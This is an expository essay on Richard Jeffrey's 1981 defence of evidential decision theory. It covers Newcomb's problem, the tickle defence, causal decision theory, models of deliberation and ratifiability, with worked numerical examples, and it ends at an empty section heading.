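# Richard Jeffrey's "The Logic of Decision Defended" (1981) and Evidential Decision Theory

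## Jeffrey's theory of choice and the objection from Newcomb's problem, 1965 to 1981

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) published "The Logic of Decision Defended" in the journal *Synthese* in 1981. The paper belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure how her acts will turn out. In his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey had proposed that she should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one whose performance would give her the highest expectation of how things will go. Philosophers now call this rule evidential decision theory (EDT). During the 1970s, many of them came to believe, because of a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes called Newcomb's problem, that the rule fails to distinguish signs of good outcomes from causes of them. Several of them developed a rival, causal decision theory (CDT).

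The 1981 paper is Jeffrey's reply to the objection from Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey thought the choice that EDT seems to require in that problem was mistaken, but he argued that his rule does not lead to it when the agent knows her own final beliefs and desires. This argument is called the tickle defence. To follow it, a reader needs to know the 1965 theory, Newcomb's problem, and the causal theory that Jeffrey hoped to do without.

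### Desirability

Jeffrey was departing from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) keeps acts, states and consequences apart. The agent is unsure which state the world is in, so she gives the states probabilities. She cares about consequences, so she gives them utilities. An act links each state to a consequence and has no probability of its own. To find the expected utility of an act A, Savage weights the utility of A's result in each state S by the plain probability of that state:

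EU(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A, S)

Jeffrey put everything into a single stock of propositions and left the division into acts, states and consequences to whoever applies the theory, as Joyce explains in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*. An act is then just a proposition that the agent can make true if she likes, such as "I bring red wine". Since acts are propositions they have probabilities, and it makes sense to ask how probable a state is given an act. This conditional probability, P(S|A), is the probability of A and S together divided by the probability of A. Jeffrey used it where Savage had used P(S):

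V(A) = Σ P(S|A) · V(A&S)

V(A), the desirability of A, measures how good the news would be that A is true. It is the average value of the ways A could be true, weighted by their probability given A. The agent works out V for each of her options and makes true the one with the highest V.

The formula does not require A to be an act. Jeffrey remarks in his later chapter *Decision* that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she has no influence on the weather. The same V ranks propositions about the weather and propositions about her acts. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* illustrates the point with gambles, where the calculation is the same whether the agent or somebody else picks the gamble.

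The formula also gives the same V(A) however the agent divides up the possibilities, whether into "rain" and "no rain" or into "rain", "snow" and "dry". Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, counts this property, called partition invariance, among those that every reasonable theory of choice must have. Savage's formula lacks it, and can give badly wrong answers if the agent picks the wrong states.

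### Where dominance reasoning fails

Jeffrey's own example of such a failure concerns nuclear deterrence. A nation must decide whether to arm, knowing that its rival will follow its lead. War is worse with nuclear weapons than without them, and so is peace, because of accidents. Titelbaum fills in the values like this:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in each column. The principle of dominance, on which an agent should prefer an act that does better than its rival in every state, therefore favours disarming. So does Savage's formula, whatever single probability the nation gives to war. But an advocate of deterrence believes that the choice affects which column the world ends up in. Suppose she puts the probability of war at 0.1 if her country arms and at 0.8 if it disarms. Jeffrey's formula then gives

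V(arm) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10

V(disarm) = 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

and arming comes out ahead. She may be wrong about deterrence, of course. Given what she believes, though, the dominance argument is a bad one, in the same way that it would be bad for a student to skip studying on the ground that the effort is wasted if he passes and wasted if he fails.

Savage knew about this limit and required the agent to choose states that do not depend on her acts. Jeffrey objected that people often deliberate with states that do depend on their acts, and worried that an agent might not be able to find any others. His formula lets her use whatever states she has.

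It also does this without mentioning causes, which Jeffrey valued a good deal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, says that part of the original motive for the system was to handle states that depend on acts without using "causally loaded concepts". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the attraction was economy. Philosophers have never agreed on what causation is, whereas probability and desirability have a clear mathematics, and if conditional probabilities can register the influence of acts on states, a theory of choice does not need a less clear concept. Skyrms adds, however, that anyone who applies the theory must still decide which propositions the agent has the power to make true, which is already a causal judgement.

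The deterrence example worked because the advocate's conditional probabilities differed for a causal reason. But V depends only on the numbers 0.1 and 0.8, so it would be the same if they differed for some other reason.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published a case of that kind in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted hers. If it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, it put the $1,000,000 inside, and if it predicted that she would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all of this before she chooses.

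| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case with a predictor who is right nine times in ten. The agent's probability for the million is then 9/10 if she takes one box and 1/10 if she takes both. Counting each dollar as one unit of value,

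V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and EDT favours one box by a wide margin.

The predictor does not need to be anything like this good. Write p for the probability of the million given that she takes one box, and q for its probability given that she takes both. The first option is worth 1,000,000p. The second is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which simplifies to 1,000,000q + 1,000. One box therefore has the higher desirability whenever

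1,000,000(p − q) > 1,000, that is, whenever p − q > 0.001.

A predictor who is equally accurate with both kinds of chooser passes this threshold by being right slightly more than 50.05 per cent of the time. So the puzzle remains even if near-perfect prediction is impossible. A weak correlation is enough if the prize that depends on the prediction is large compared with the sure $1,000.

The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on these probabilities. By the time the agent chooses, the being has made its prediction and the million is either in the box or not, and nothing she does now can change that. If it is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way she is $1,000 better off taking both, even though taking only one would be excellent evidence that the million is there. This is dominance reasoning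 again, but without the fault it had in the deterrence case, because her act has no influence on which column she is in.

Defenders of taking one box retort, in David Lewis's wording as quoted by Titelbaum, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" People who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. The usual reply is that the being set out to reward irrational choosers, and that those who took both boxes never had a chance to get a million. This reply has not convinced everyone. Titelbaum reports a November 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent towards taking one, while the rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

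Jeffrey agreed with those who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he thought the formula gave the wrong answer.

### Fisher's smoking gene

Readers who find the predictor too fanciful can use a medical example with the same structure. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the possibility that smoking does not cause lung cancer. He suggested that a variant of one gene might both incline people to smoke and make them more likely to get the disease. Fisher was wrong about cigarettes, but decision theorists kept using his hypothesis because it makes a clear example.

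Suppose that a smoker believes it and enjoys smoking. Continuing to smoke is bad news for her, because it is a sign that she has the bad variant and so a sign of cancer to come. But smoking does her no harm, since on this hypothesis her genes settled her risk before she lit a cigarette. Quitting would not lower that risk, but it would, as Jeffrey puts it in *Decision*, testify to her membership in the low-risk group. If the correlation is strong enough, V ranks quitting above smoking, and she gives up a pleasure for the sake of a favourable symptom. Titelbaum describes this sort of abstinence with a phrase of Brian Skyrms's from 1980, "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms."

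The gene case also illustrates a relation that Jeffrey's 1981 argument depends on. Someone who already knows which variant she carries learns nothing more about her chance of cancer from the fact that she smokes, so her knowledge of the gene *screens off* the act from the disease. The smoker in the example lacks that knowledge, which is why her own behaviour can still frighten her.

### The causal alternative

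The critics' remedy was to change the weights. In its most compact form, causal decision theory ranks acts by

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A&K)

where each K is a full hypothesis about matters that the agent's present act cannot influence, and keeps its unconditional probability whichever act she is considering. In Newcomb's problem the relevant hypotheses are that the million is in the box and that it is not. Let m be the agent's probability that it is there. Then U(one box) = 1,000,000m and U(both boxes) = 1,000,000m + 1,000. Both boxes win by $1,000 whatever m is, and the predictor's accuracy drops out.

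This looks like a return to Savage, and in a way it is. The deterrence case comes out right nonetheless, because a K can describe how outcomes depend on acts. The advocate of deterrence might give probability 0.1 to "war whatever we do", 0.2 to "peace whatever we do", and 0.7 to "peace if we arm, war if we disarm". Her nation's decision does not affect which of these is true. Weighting by them gives

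U(arm) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 0 = −10

U(disarm) = 0.1 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 + 0.7 × (−50) = −30

which are the figures that Jeffrey's formula produced. CDT and EDT part company only where an act is evidence for something it does not bring about.

The idea goes back to Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who worked on the logic of "if". In a letter to Lewis dated 21 May 1972, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), he proposed replacing P(S|A) with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would come about". In Newcomb's problem the prediction does not depend on the choice, so "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both, the million would be there" are equally probable, and taking both boxes has the higher expected utility.

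Stalnaker granted that an agent who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million. But he wrote that she has no reason to regret her choice, since by acting differently she "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". In the same letter he considered a man who finds Fisher's story and the ordinary causal story about smoking equally likely. The conditional probability of cancer given smoking reflects both stories, while the probability that he *would* get cancer *if* he smoked reflects only the added risk that smoking itself might cause.

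Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion into a theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which circulated from January 1976 and was published in 1978. They started from the idea that a person weighing a major decision rationally asks what would happen if she performed each act. Their two kinds of expected utility are V, which uses conditional probabilities and measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and U, which uses the probabilities of conditionals and measures how well the act serves the agent's ends. They held that agents should choose by U.

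Their version has a weak spot, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an untossed coin. It may be neither true that the coin would land heads if someone tossed it, nor true that it would land tails. In that case the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one, and the sum no longer makes sense. Skyrms avoided the difficulty in 1980 by dropping the conditionals. He separated the factors outside the agent's influence, K, from those within it, C, and calculated in two stages:

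U(A) = Σ P(K) · [Σ P(C|K&A) · V(A&K&C)]

In the coin example, K might be the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Given that hypothesis and a toss, heads has probability one half, so a bet that pays $2 on heads is worth $1. The agent needs no view about how the coin would have landed. She then averages the bet's value over her hypotheses about the coin's bias.

Lewis published *Causal decision theory* in 1981 (reprinted in 1988), the same year as Jeffrey's defence. He called the noncausal theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical" but not quite right, because in Newcomb problems it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". He took each K to be a *dependency hypothesis*, which specifies in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent her present acts can affect, and how. With K understood this way, the compact formula is Lewis's, and expanding V(A&K)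 gives Skyrms's two-stage sum.

Lewis thought that the causal theorists, among whom he also counted Howard Sobel, shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Armendt, who later supplied foundations for causal decision theory, agreed that the four versions were alike in spirit but found their differences philosophically significant. The differences do not matter for Newcomb's problem or the smoking gene case, since all four versions favour taking both boxes and continuing to smoke.

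Causal decision theory still uses V to measure the worth of an act together with a hypothesis, and Joyce argued in 2000 that nobody can formulate the theory adequately without Jeffrey's account of desirability. The causal theorists added the requirement that the agent first sort the facts into those she can influence and those she cannot. Jeffrey had built his theory to make that sorting unnecessary. He agreed with them about which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, and in 1981 he tried to reach their answer by keeping the formula for V and asking which probabilities a deliberating agent should put into it.

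## The 1981 argument and whether deliberation bears it out

A person's probabilities can change while she is deciding. When she first hears about the two boxes, she may regard taking only one as strong evidence that it contains the million. In *The Logic of Decision Defended*, Jeffrey held that these early probabilities are the wrong ones to use. He wrote, in a passage that Huttegger quotes, that the preferences on which a person acts correspond to "my credences and desirabilities at the end of deliberation", where credences are degrees of belief. By then she knows what she believes and wants, and Jeffrey thought that her act would tell her nothing more about what is in the box.

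### Tickles and metatickles

In this literature, a tickle is an inner sign that reliably indicates the state of the world. Huttegger imagines an agent whose left little finger tickles if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has checked her finger, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the money is there.

The smoking gene offers a less fanciful case. Suppose that the bad variant inclines people to smoke by making them crave cigarettes. Take 1,000 people who have the craving, of whom 800 carry the variant, and 1,000 who lack it, of whom 100 carry the variant. Nine in ten of the first group smoke and one in ten of the second, carriers and non-carriers alike. The numbers of carriers are then:

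| | Among smokers | Among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 |
| People without it | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Everyone | 730 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 |

To someone who knows nothing about cravings, smoking looks like a very bad sign, since 73 per cent of smokers carry the variant and only 17 per cent of non-smokers do. But a woman who knows she has the craving should put her chance of carrying the variant at 80 per cent whether she smokes or not. Her knowledge of the craving screens off the act from the gene, so V no longer gives her a reason to quit.

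Nature might not supply a convenient craving in every case. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has something that does the same work, namely a true proposition about her own beliefs and desires. He called it a metatickle. He published the argument in 1981, in the same volume of *Synthese* as Jeffrey's paper, and developed it the following year in a book. It runs as follows:

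1. In a Newcomb problem some common cause lies behind both the act and the state. In the two-box case it is whatever feature of the agent the predictor picked up on.
2. The common cause can lead a rational person to an act only "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that the act comes out best when he evaluates his options. The agent believes this about herself.
3. By the end of deliberation she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
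4. Her act therefore gives her no further evidence about the common cause, and so none about the state.

Write T for the proposition that describes her final beliefs and desires. The fourth step amounts to P(S|A&T) = P(S|T) for every act A and state S, and from this it follows that

Σ P(S|A&T) · V(A&S) = Σ P(S|T) · V(A&S)

The left side is the desirability of A for an agent who knows T. If her act cannot influence the states, the right side is the quantity that causal decision theorists tell her to maximise. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), concluded that the evidential rule prescribes the same acts as CDT, both in the alleged counterexamples and in general. Like Jeffrey, he thought taking both boxes was correct.

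Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, objected that this conclusion follows only when the right act is dominant. In other cases, such as his popcorn problem, an evidential deliberator may, by deliberating, change her probabilities for the states on the way to T and end up choosing an act that CDT would have rejected at the start. Newcomb's problem has a dominant act, so the objection doesn't apply to the argument there.

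Jeffrey's version, in the lines Huttegger quotes, rests on the difference between initial and final beliefs and does not mention a common cause. Huttegger thinks the defence does not need one. Eells later gave up part of his causal assumption. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), he and Elliott Sober defended EDT without assuming that a common cause makes its effects independent of each other. Gary Malinas gave a separate reason for attending to final beliefs in *Reflective coherence and Newcomb problems* (1993). He argued that people who take one box fail to match their beliefs during deliberation to the ones they will have when they act, and that a bookmaker could exploit the mismatch with a series of bets that would take whatever they had gained.

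### The prisoner's dilemma

Jeffrey applied the argument to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem that needs no predictor. Two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), had described the case as two Newcomb problems side by side, with each prisoner's choice serving as the state in the other's problem. Sobel reproduces the values that Jeffrey used in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, where each year in prison counts as −1:

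| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| I confess | −4 | 0 |
| I stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing is better by 6 if the other confesses and by 1 if he does not. But suppose the prisoners think so much alike that each expects the other to match his choice nine times in ten. Then

V(silent) = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9

V(confess) = 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 0 = −3.6

and the evidential rule favours silence, which Jeffrey considered bad advice.

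Those figures apply at the start of deliberation. By the end, a prisoner knows his own decision, and since the other man reasons as he does, Jeffrey wrote, he already knows "nearly as much about [the other man's] choice" as he will after acting. Let q be the probability he now gives to the other man confessing, which is the same whether or not he confesses himself. Then V(confess) = −4q and V(silent) = −10q − (1 − q) = −1 − 9q. Confessing has the higher value by 1 + 5q, which is positive for any q.

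Jeffrey wrote "nearly", and how much that qualification matters depends on the stakes. If the prisoners match with probability r, silence is worth 9r − 10 and confession −4r, so silence is better only when r is above 10/13, about 77 per cent. The evidential rule can therefore recommend confession even if self-knowledge leaves much of the correlation in place. In Newcomb's problem the threshold is only 0.001, so much less correlation can remain before the rule recommends taking one box. It would do so if the predictor could still be right 50.1 per cent of the time about an agent who knew her own mind.

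### Slips between choosing and acting

What an agent knows about her beliefs and desires tells her about her choices, whereas the formula for V concerns her acts. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, pointed out that Eells therefore needs a further premise about the occasions on which people choose one thing and do another. It is enough if slips are symmetric, in the sense that for each state S

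P(A & she chooses not-A & T & S) = P(not-A & she chooses A & T & S)

In that case, slips in one direction cancel slips in the other, so given T and S she is exactly as likely to do A as to choose it. Her acts therefore give no evidence about S if her choices give none.

The premise can fail. In Bas van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner believes that if something makes him stay silent after deciding to confess, the same thing has probably happened to the other. Such a slip does not come from his beliefs and desires, so knowing them does not remove the correlation. Eells and Sober answered that an agent who expects her act to follow the correlation however she deliberates should not treat her problem as one for decision theory. They added that lesser failures of symmetry make decision theory correspondingly less appropriate. Armendt accepted their answer for the extreme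 case but doubted that appropriateness comes in degrees of this sort. He seems right, because people who know that they do not always carry out their decisions still have good reason to decide well, and slips can be correlated without making deliberation pointless.

### Agents who do not know their own minds

In his reply, which Huttegger quotes from the 1981 paper *Causal decision theory*, Lewis concedes that the tickle defence does establish that "a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent", at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objects that a theory of decision should also serve people who are only partly rational. Such a person's choices may be influenced by something other than her beliefs and desires, or she may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until she acts. A smoker might learn how badly she wanted a cigarette only by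 finding that she had lit one. Her act still gives her news about herself, and the evidential rule may still recommend that she abstain for the sake of that news.

Eells took this objection seriously. In a 1985 remark that Sobel quotes, he said that a decision theory should ideally be applicable to "less sophisticated agents". Huttegger is less troubled, because every normative theory idealises. An agent who follows CDT needs probabilities for complete hypotheses about what depends on what, which may also be beyond an ordinary person. Huttegger therefore thinks it is fair to compare the best versions of the two theories. He also cites Stalnaker's observation that access to one's own beliefs need not be conscious, since a person who can have unconscious beliefs can also have unconscious beliefs about them.

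This is a reasonable defence of idealisation, but the two theories do not depend on it equally in Newcomb's problem. An agent needs very little insight into herself to follow the causal calculation, whereas the evidential calculation favours taking both boxes only after self-knowledge has removed almost all of the correlation between her choice and the prediction.

### Skyrms's model of deliberation

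Lewis granted that an ideal agent would be safe. Brian Skyrms, in a 1982 paper also called *Causal Decision Theory*, asked whether deliberation would lead even an ideal agent to the state Jeffrey and Eells described. Huttegger sets out the model in detail.

An agent who finds herself leaning towards one box gains some evidence that the million is there. That evidence may change the desirabilities of her options, which may in turn change which way she leans, and the process repeats. Let x be her current probability that she will end up taking both boxes. Skyrms assumed that x rises while taking both boxes is more desirable, falls while taking one box is more desirable, and stays constant when the two are equally desirable.

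The result then depends on whether the conditional probabilities of the million change during deliberation. If they stay at 9/10 and 1/10, x falls and the agent takes one box. They stay fixed if she learns from deliberation only which act she is likely to perform. Eells and Jeffrey supposed that she also learns about her attitudes and that this knowledge weakens the correlation. Skyrms put their idea into the model by assuming that the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

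Suppose, purely for illustration, that the gap is 3.2x(1 − x). When she is evenly divided, the gap is 0.8, the difference between 9/10 and 1/10. Taking one box leads taking both by 1,000,000 times the gap, minus 1,000.

| Probability of taking both, x | Gap | Lead of one box over both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 799,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.288 | 287,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0317 | 30,680 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 2,197 |
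| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | −680 |

An undecided agent moves towards taking one box, and the correlation fades as she grows surer. Near x = 0.0003 the gap reaches 0.001 and her options tie. If she became any surer of taking one box, taking both would look better and x would rise again, and the reverse would happen if she became less sure. So she stays there, almost certain of taking one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

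The curve has a second tie near x = 0.9997, and an agent who starts above it becomes certain of taking both boxes. An agent who starts anywhere between zero and that point ends up at 0.0003. So she reaches the answer Jeffrey wanted only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of it before she begins. Other curves would put the ties elsewhere, but any smooth curve that begins at zero and rises above 0.001 produces a sticking point of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the prisoners are as likely to match on confession as on silence, the same curve leaves an undecided prisoner stuck at a probability of about 0.21 of confessing.

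At the point where deliberation gets stuck, the evidential rule permits either act, while CDT still forbids taking one box. The two theories therefore disagree even when the correlation fades as Eells and Jeffrey said it would.

Eells replied in 1984 with a different account of deliberation, in which an agent who feels some urgency to act avoids lingering in indecision. Huttegger objects that an agent's preferences do not express her impatience, so a theory that relies on it is a new theory rather than EDT. He also objects that it is unclear whether impatience would push her towards taking both boxes. With the numbers above, it would more naturally push her towards taking one box, since at x = 0.0003 she is already very close to doing so.

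### Huttegger's repair

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for x but changes the assumption about the correlation. Skyrms had made the gap between the two conditional probabilities depend on how certain the agent is of her act, which in effect equates finishing deliberation with becoming certain. But a person can finish deliberating and still be undecided. Huttegger therefore lets the two probabilities vary independently of her certainty and assumes that, whatever she is currently inclined to do, they move towards each other and stay equal once they meet.

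This removes the sticking point. Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection. After nine rounds it is about 0.0016, and the agent is still moving towards taking one box. After ten it is about 0.0008, too small to outweigh the sure $1,000, so she starts moving towards taking both. The gap keeps shrinking, so she never has reason to turn back. She may come very close to settling on one box before she changes direction, but unless she has become completely certain of it, she ends up taking both. In the simplest form of the model, she finishes with even odds that the million is there, which Huttegger regards as an accident of requiring the two conditional probabilities to add up to one. When they can vary separately, one natural way of completing the model has her end up certain that the box is empty.

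The two models differ over what happens when the acts are equally desirable. Skyrms's agent treats the tie as a sign that she has nothing left to learn. Huttegger asks why she should stop there, when her act is still evidence about the box and further thought might explain why. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, has since extended Huttegger's framework to a problem in which, whichever city a man travels to, his going is a sign that Death is waiting for him there.

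Huttegger's result depends mostly on the new assumption, because if reflection is bound to close the gap, an evidential agent is bound to favour both boxes in the end. His model shows that a sensible process of deliberation *could* reach Jeffrey's conclusion, which Skyrms's result had put in doubt. But Huttegger holds that reflection does not always close the gap. Deliberation may repeat itself without producing new information, or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover by examining her beliefs and desires.

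A stronger principle would rule out the second possibility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that a chooser's present volition is, for her, "irrelevant to any past event", although it may be a sign of the past to other people or to herself later. If so, a free choice can't give the person making it evidence about a prediction that somebody has already made. Huttegger claims independence only for an agent who acts with what he calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. Someone who thinks hidden factors also influence her choice is partly a spectator of her own behaviour. Huttegger admits that she may end up taking one box, and he sees nothing obviously irrational in her belief.

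Such agents are hard to dismiss as oddities, because the usual version of Newcomb's problem encourages the reader to become one. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices may well know something about them that they don't know themselves. It would not need to know much more than they do, since a very weak correlation is enough. A follower of CDT who believed the same thing about the predictor would be in an equally awkward position about self-knowledge. She would still take both boxes, but Huttegger remarks that she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

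## Ratifiability and Jeffrey's later views, 1983 to 2004

The tickle defence depends on what an agent actually learns about herself while she deliberates. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey required only that she suppose, for each option in turn, that she has finally decided on it, and ask whether she would still want to go through with it. Sobel suggests that Jeffrey made the change partly to accommodate less sophisticated agents, the kind Lewis and Eells had worried about.

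### Ratifiable decisions

An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, it is at least as desirable as every alternative. Jeffrey's new rule was to make ratifiable decisions. The version he called romantic was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." This rule replaces the instruction to maximise desirability, so it revises the 1965 theory, which the tickle defence had left unchanged.

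The rule needs a distinction between deciding to do something and doing it. Write dA for the proposition that the agent's final decision is to do A. Then A is ratifiable when

V(A | dA) ≥ V(B | dA) for every alternative B

where V(B | dA) is the desirability of B for someone who is sure that she has decided on A. That quantity makes sense only if people can fail to do what they have finally decided to do. Jeffrey thought they could, since a stroke might prevent a prisoner from confessing. Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, a Swedish critique of the new rule, had doubts. He asked how anyone could fail to carry out a final decision to stay at home in such a way that he went to the cinema instead.

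In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose again that the prisoners match nine times in ten. Suppose also that a prisoner's decision tells him everything that his act could tell him about the other man. If he has decided to confess, the other man confesses with probability 0.9 whatever he himself goes on to do. If he has decided to stay silent, the figure is 0.1. With the prison terms used earlier, the values are:

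| | Value of confessing | Value of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to confess | −3.6 | −9.1 |
| Having decided to stay silent | −0.4 | −1.9 |

The 1965 rule compares −3.6 with −1.9 and recommends silence. The new rule compares only values in the same row, and confessing has the higher value in both rows. Confession is therefore ratifiable and silence is not. For the same reason, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem.

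Accounts of when Jeffrey adopted the ratifiability rule differ. Sobel writes that Jeffrey held it in "The Logic of Decision Defended" in 1981 and had changed his mind by 1983. Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, cites both the 1981 paper and the 1983 second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Skyrms dates the concept to the second edition, as does Joyce in *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, and Jeffrey credits that edition in a note to *Decision*. The 1981 paper's remark about acting on one's final beliefs comes close to ratifiability, so Jeffrey may have developed the rule from that paper and defined it later.

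Skyrms thought Jeffrey's definition too informal and gave a stricter one:

U(Ai | Ai) ≥ U(Aj | Ai) for every j

Here U(Aj | Ai) is the *causal* expected utility of Aj for an agent who has just learned that she does Ai. She evaluates every option using the probabilities of the states given Ai. The states must be ones she cannot influence. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this formula gives the same table as Jeffrey's. The two definitions can disagree when a failure to carry out a decision would be evidence about the state.

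### Slips and popcorn

That happens in van Fraassen's version of the dilemma, in which whatever makes one prisoner act against his decision has probably done the same to the other. A prisoner who has decided to confess but finds himself silent should then expect the other man to be silent too. If their acts still match nine times in ten, silence is worth −1.9 to him and confession −3.6, whichever he has decided on. So silence is the only ratifiable option. Jeffrey still believed the prisoner should confess, and he conceded that the case was a counterexample to his rule. In his preface he wrote that the new rule handles many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome problems. Sobel thinks he inserted the aside at the last minute. On Rabinowicz's reading, the same edition keeps the rule but limits it to cases where the decision screens off the act.

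Sobel considered van Fraassen's story possible but far-fetched, because the prisoner is nearly certain to do what he decides, and the few things that could stop him, such as a stroke or a secretly administered drug, are unlikely to affect both men at once. In Sobel's own counterexample, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, when and only when there is some to buy, and that he will go to the lobby only if this signal prompts him to. His going would be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, but it would not cause there to be any.

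Sobel describes the outcomes only as very good, bad, so-so and very bad. These numbers fit his description:

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the man's probability for popcorn is 0.02 overall, 0.9 given that he goes, and about 0.01 given that he stays. Then V is 8 for going and about −0.02 for staying, while U is −9.6 for going and −0.04 for staying. Sobel thinks it is obvious that the man should stay in his seat.

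Neither act is dominant, so removing the correlation is not enough to make the tickle defence work here. The answer also depends on how probable the man ends up thinking popcorn is. If he follows the evidential rule, he begins by favouring the lobby. When he notices this, he becomes surer that there is popcorn, which makes going look even better. If his act eventually gives him no further evidence about the popcorn, he is about 90 per cent sure of it whatever he does, so going is worth 8 and staying −1.8.

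A defender of Jeffrey could reply that CDT, applied to these final beliefs, would also recommend that the moviegoer go to the lobby. But the beliefs are suspect in this story, because his inclination to go came from a calculation rather than a signal on the screen. The reply has more force in a variant that Sobel mentions, where the manager predicts who will come and stocks popcorn accordingly. In that case, an inclination to go could be good evidence that there is popcorn, whatever the source of the inclination.

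Ratifiability does not help the man either. If he has decided to go, only an accident is likely to stop him, and an accident is no evidence about whether there is popcorn. Going is therefore ratifiable, since it is worth 8 and staying is worth −1.8. If he has decided to stay but goes after all, the signal has probably overcome him, so popcorn is likely and going is again worth about 8. Staying is therefore not ratifiable, and under Jeffrey's rule he should go for popcorn even though he is almost certain there is none.

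Skyrms's formula does better in both examples. It makes confession the only ratifiable option for van Fraassen's prisoners. In the cinema example, it makes staying ratifiable, although going remains ratifiable too. It does this by giving the states the same probabilities for every option compared, as causal decision theorists do. Joyce argued in 2007 that Jeffrey's own worries about ratificationism were not compelling, but that the valid arguments for it rely on causal decision theory as a tacit premise. Skyrms drew the practical conclusion that someone who has already identified the states she cannot influence can simply maximise U.

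### Beliefs before and after a decision

Limiting the rule to cases where decisions screen off acts does not bring it into line with CDT, as Rabinowicz showed with a problem about two travellers. They want to meet but cannot communicate. Each stands at a fork and can go left, straight on or right, and they will meet only if both go straight or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road has a heavy toll, and the left road is more comfortable than the right. Each traveller values the outcomes as follows:

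| | Other goes left | Other goes straight | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Go straight | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The travellers are psychological twins who have nearly always made the same choice in the past, usually left. Suppose one of them gives the other a probability of 0.7 of going left, 0.1 of going straight and 0.2 of going right. Going right then has the highest causal expected utility, 0.7 against 0.3 for left and −0.4 for straight. But if he decided to go right, he would expect his twin to go right too, and would wish he were going left. If he decided to go left, he would wish he were going right. Only going straight is ratifiable, because if he decided to do that, he would expect his twin to go straight too and would not wish to change his choice.

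Rabinowicz sided with CDT. Before he chooses, the traveller thinks that his twin will probably go left and that nothing he does can change this. He therefore expects that if he decided to go right, he would have a well-founded but false belief that his twin was going right. Rabinowicz asked why the traveller should choose in the light of beliefs that he now takes to be false. This is a good question for anyone who already thinks causally, but an evidential reasoner can reply that, given a decision to go right, the twin probably does go right and the belief is probably true. Rabinowicz admitted that he had no conclusive argument. Even so, by 1988 he held that considerations of this kind, to which he had earlier given some weight, give an agent no reason for or against any option.

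### Skyrms's demons

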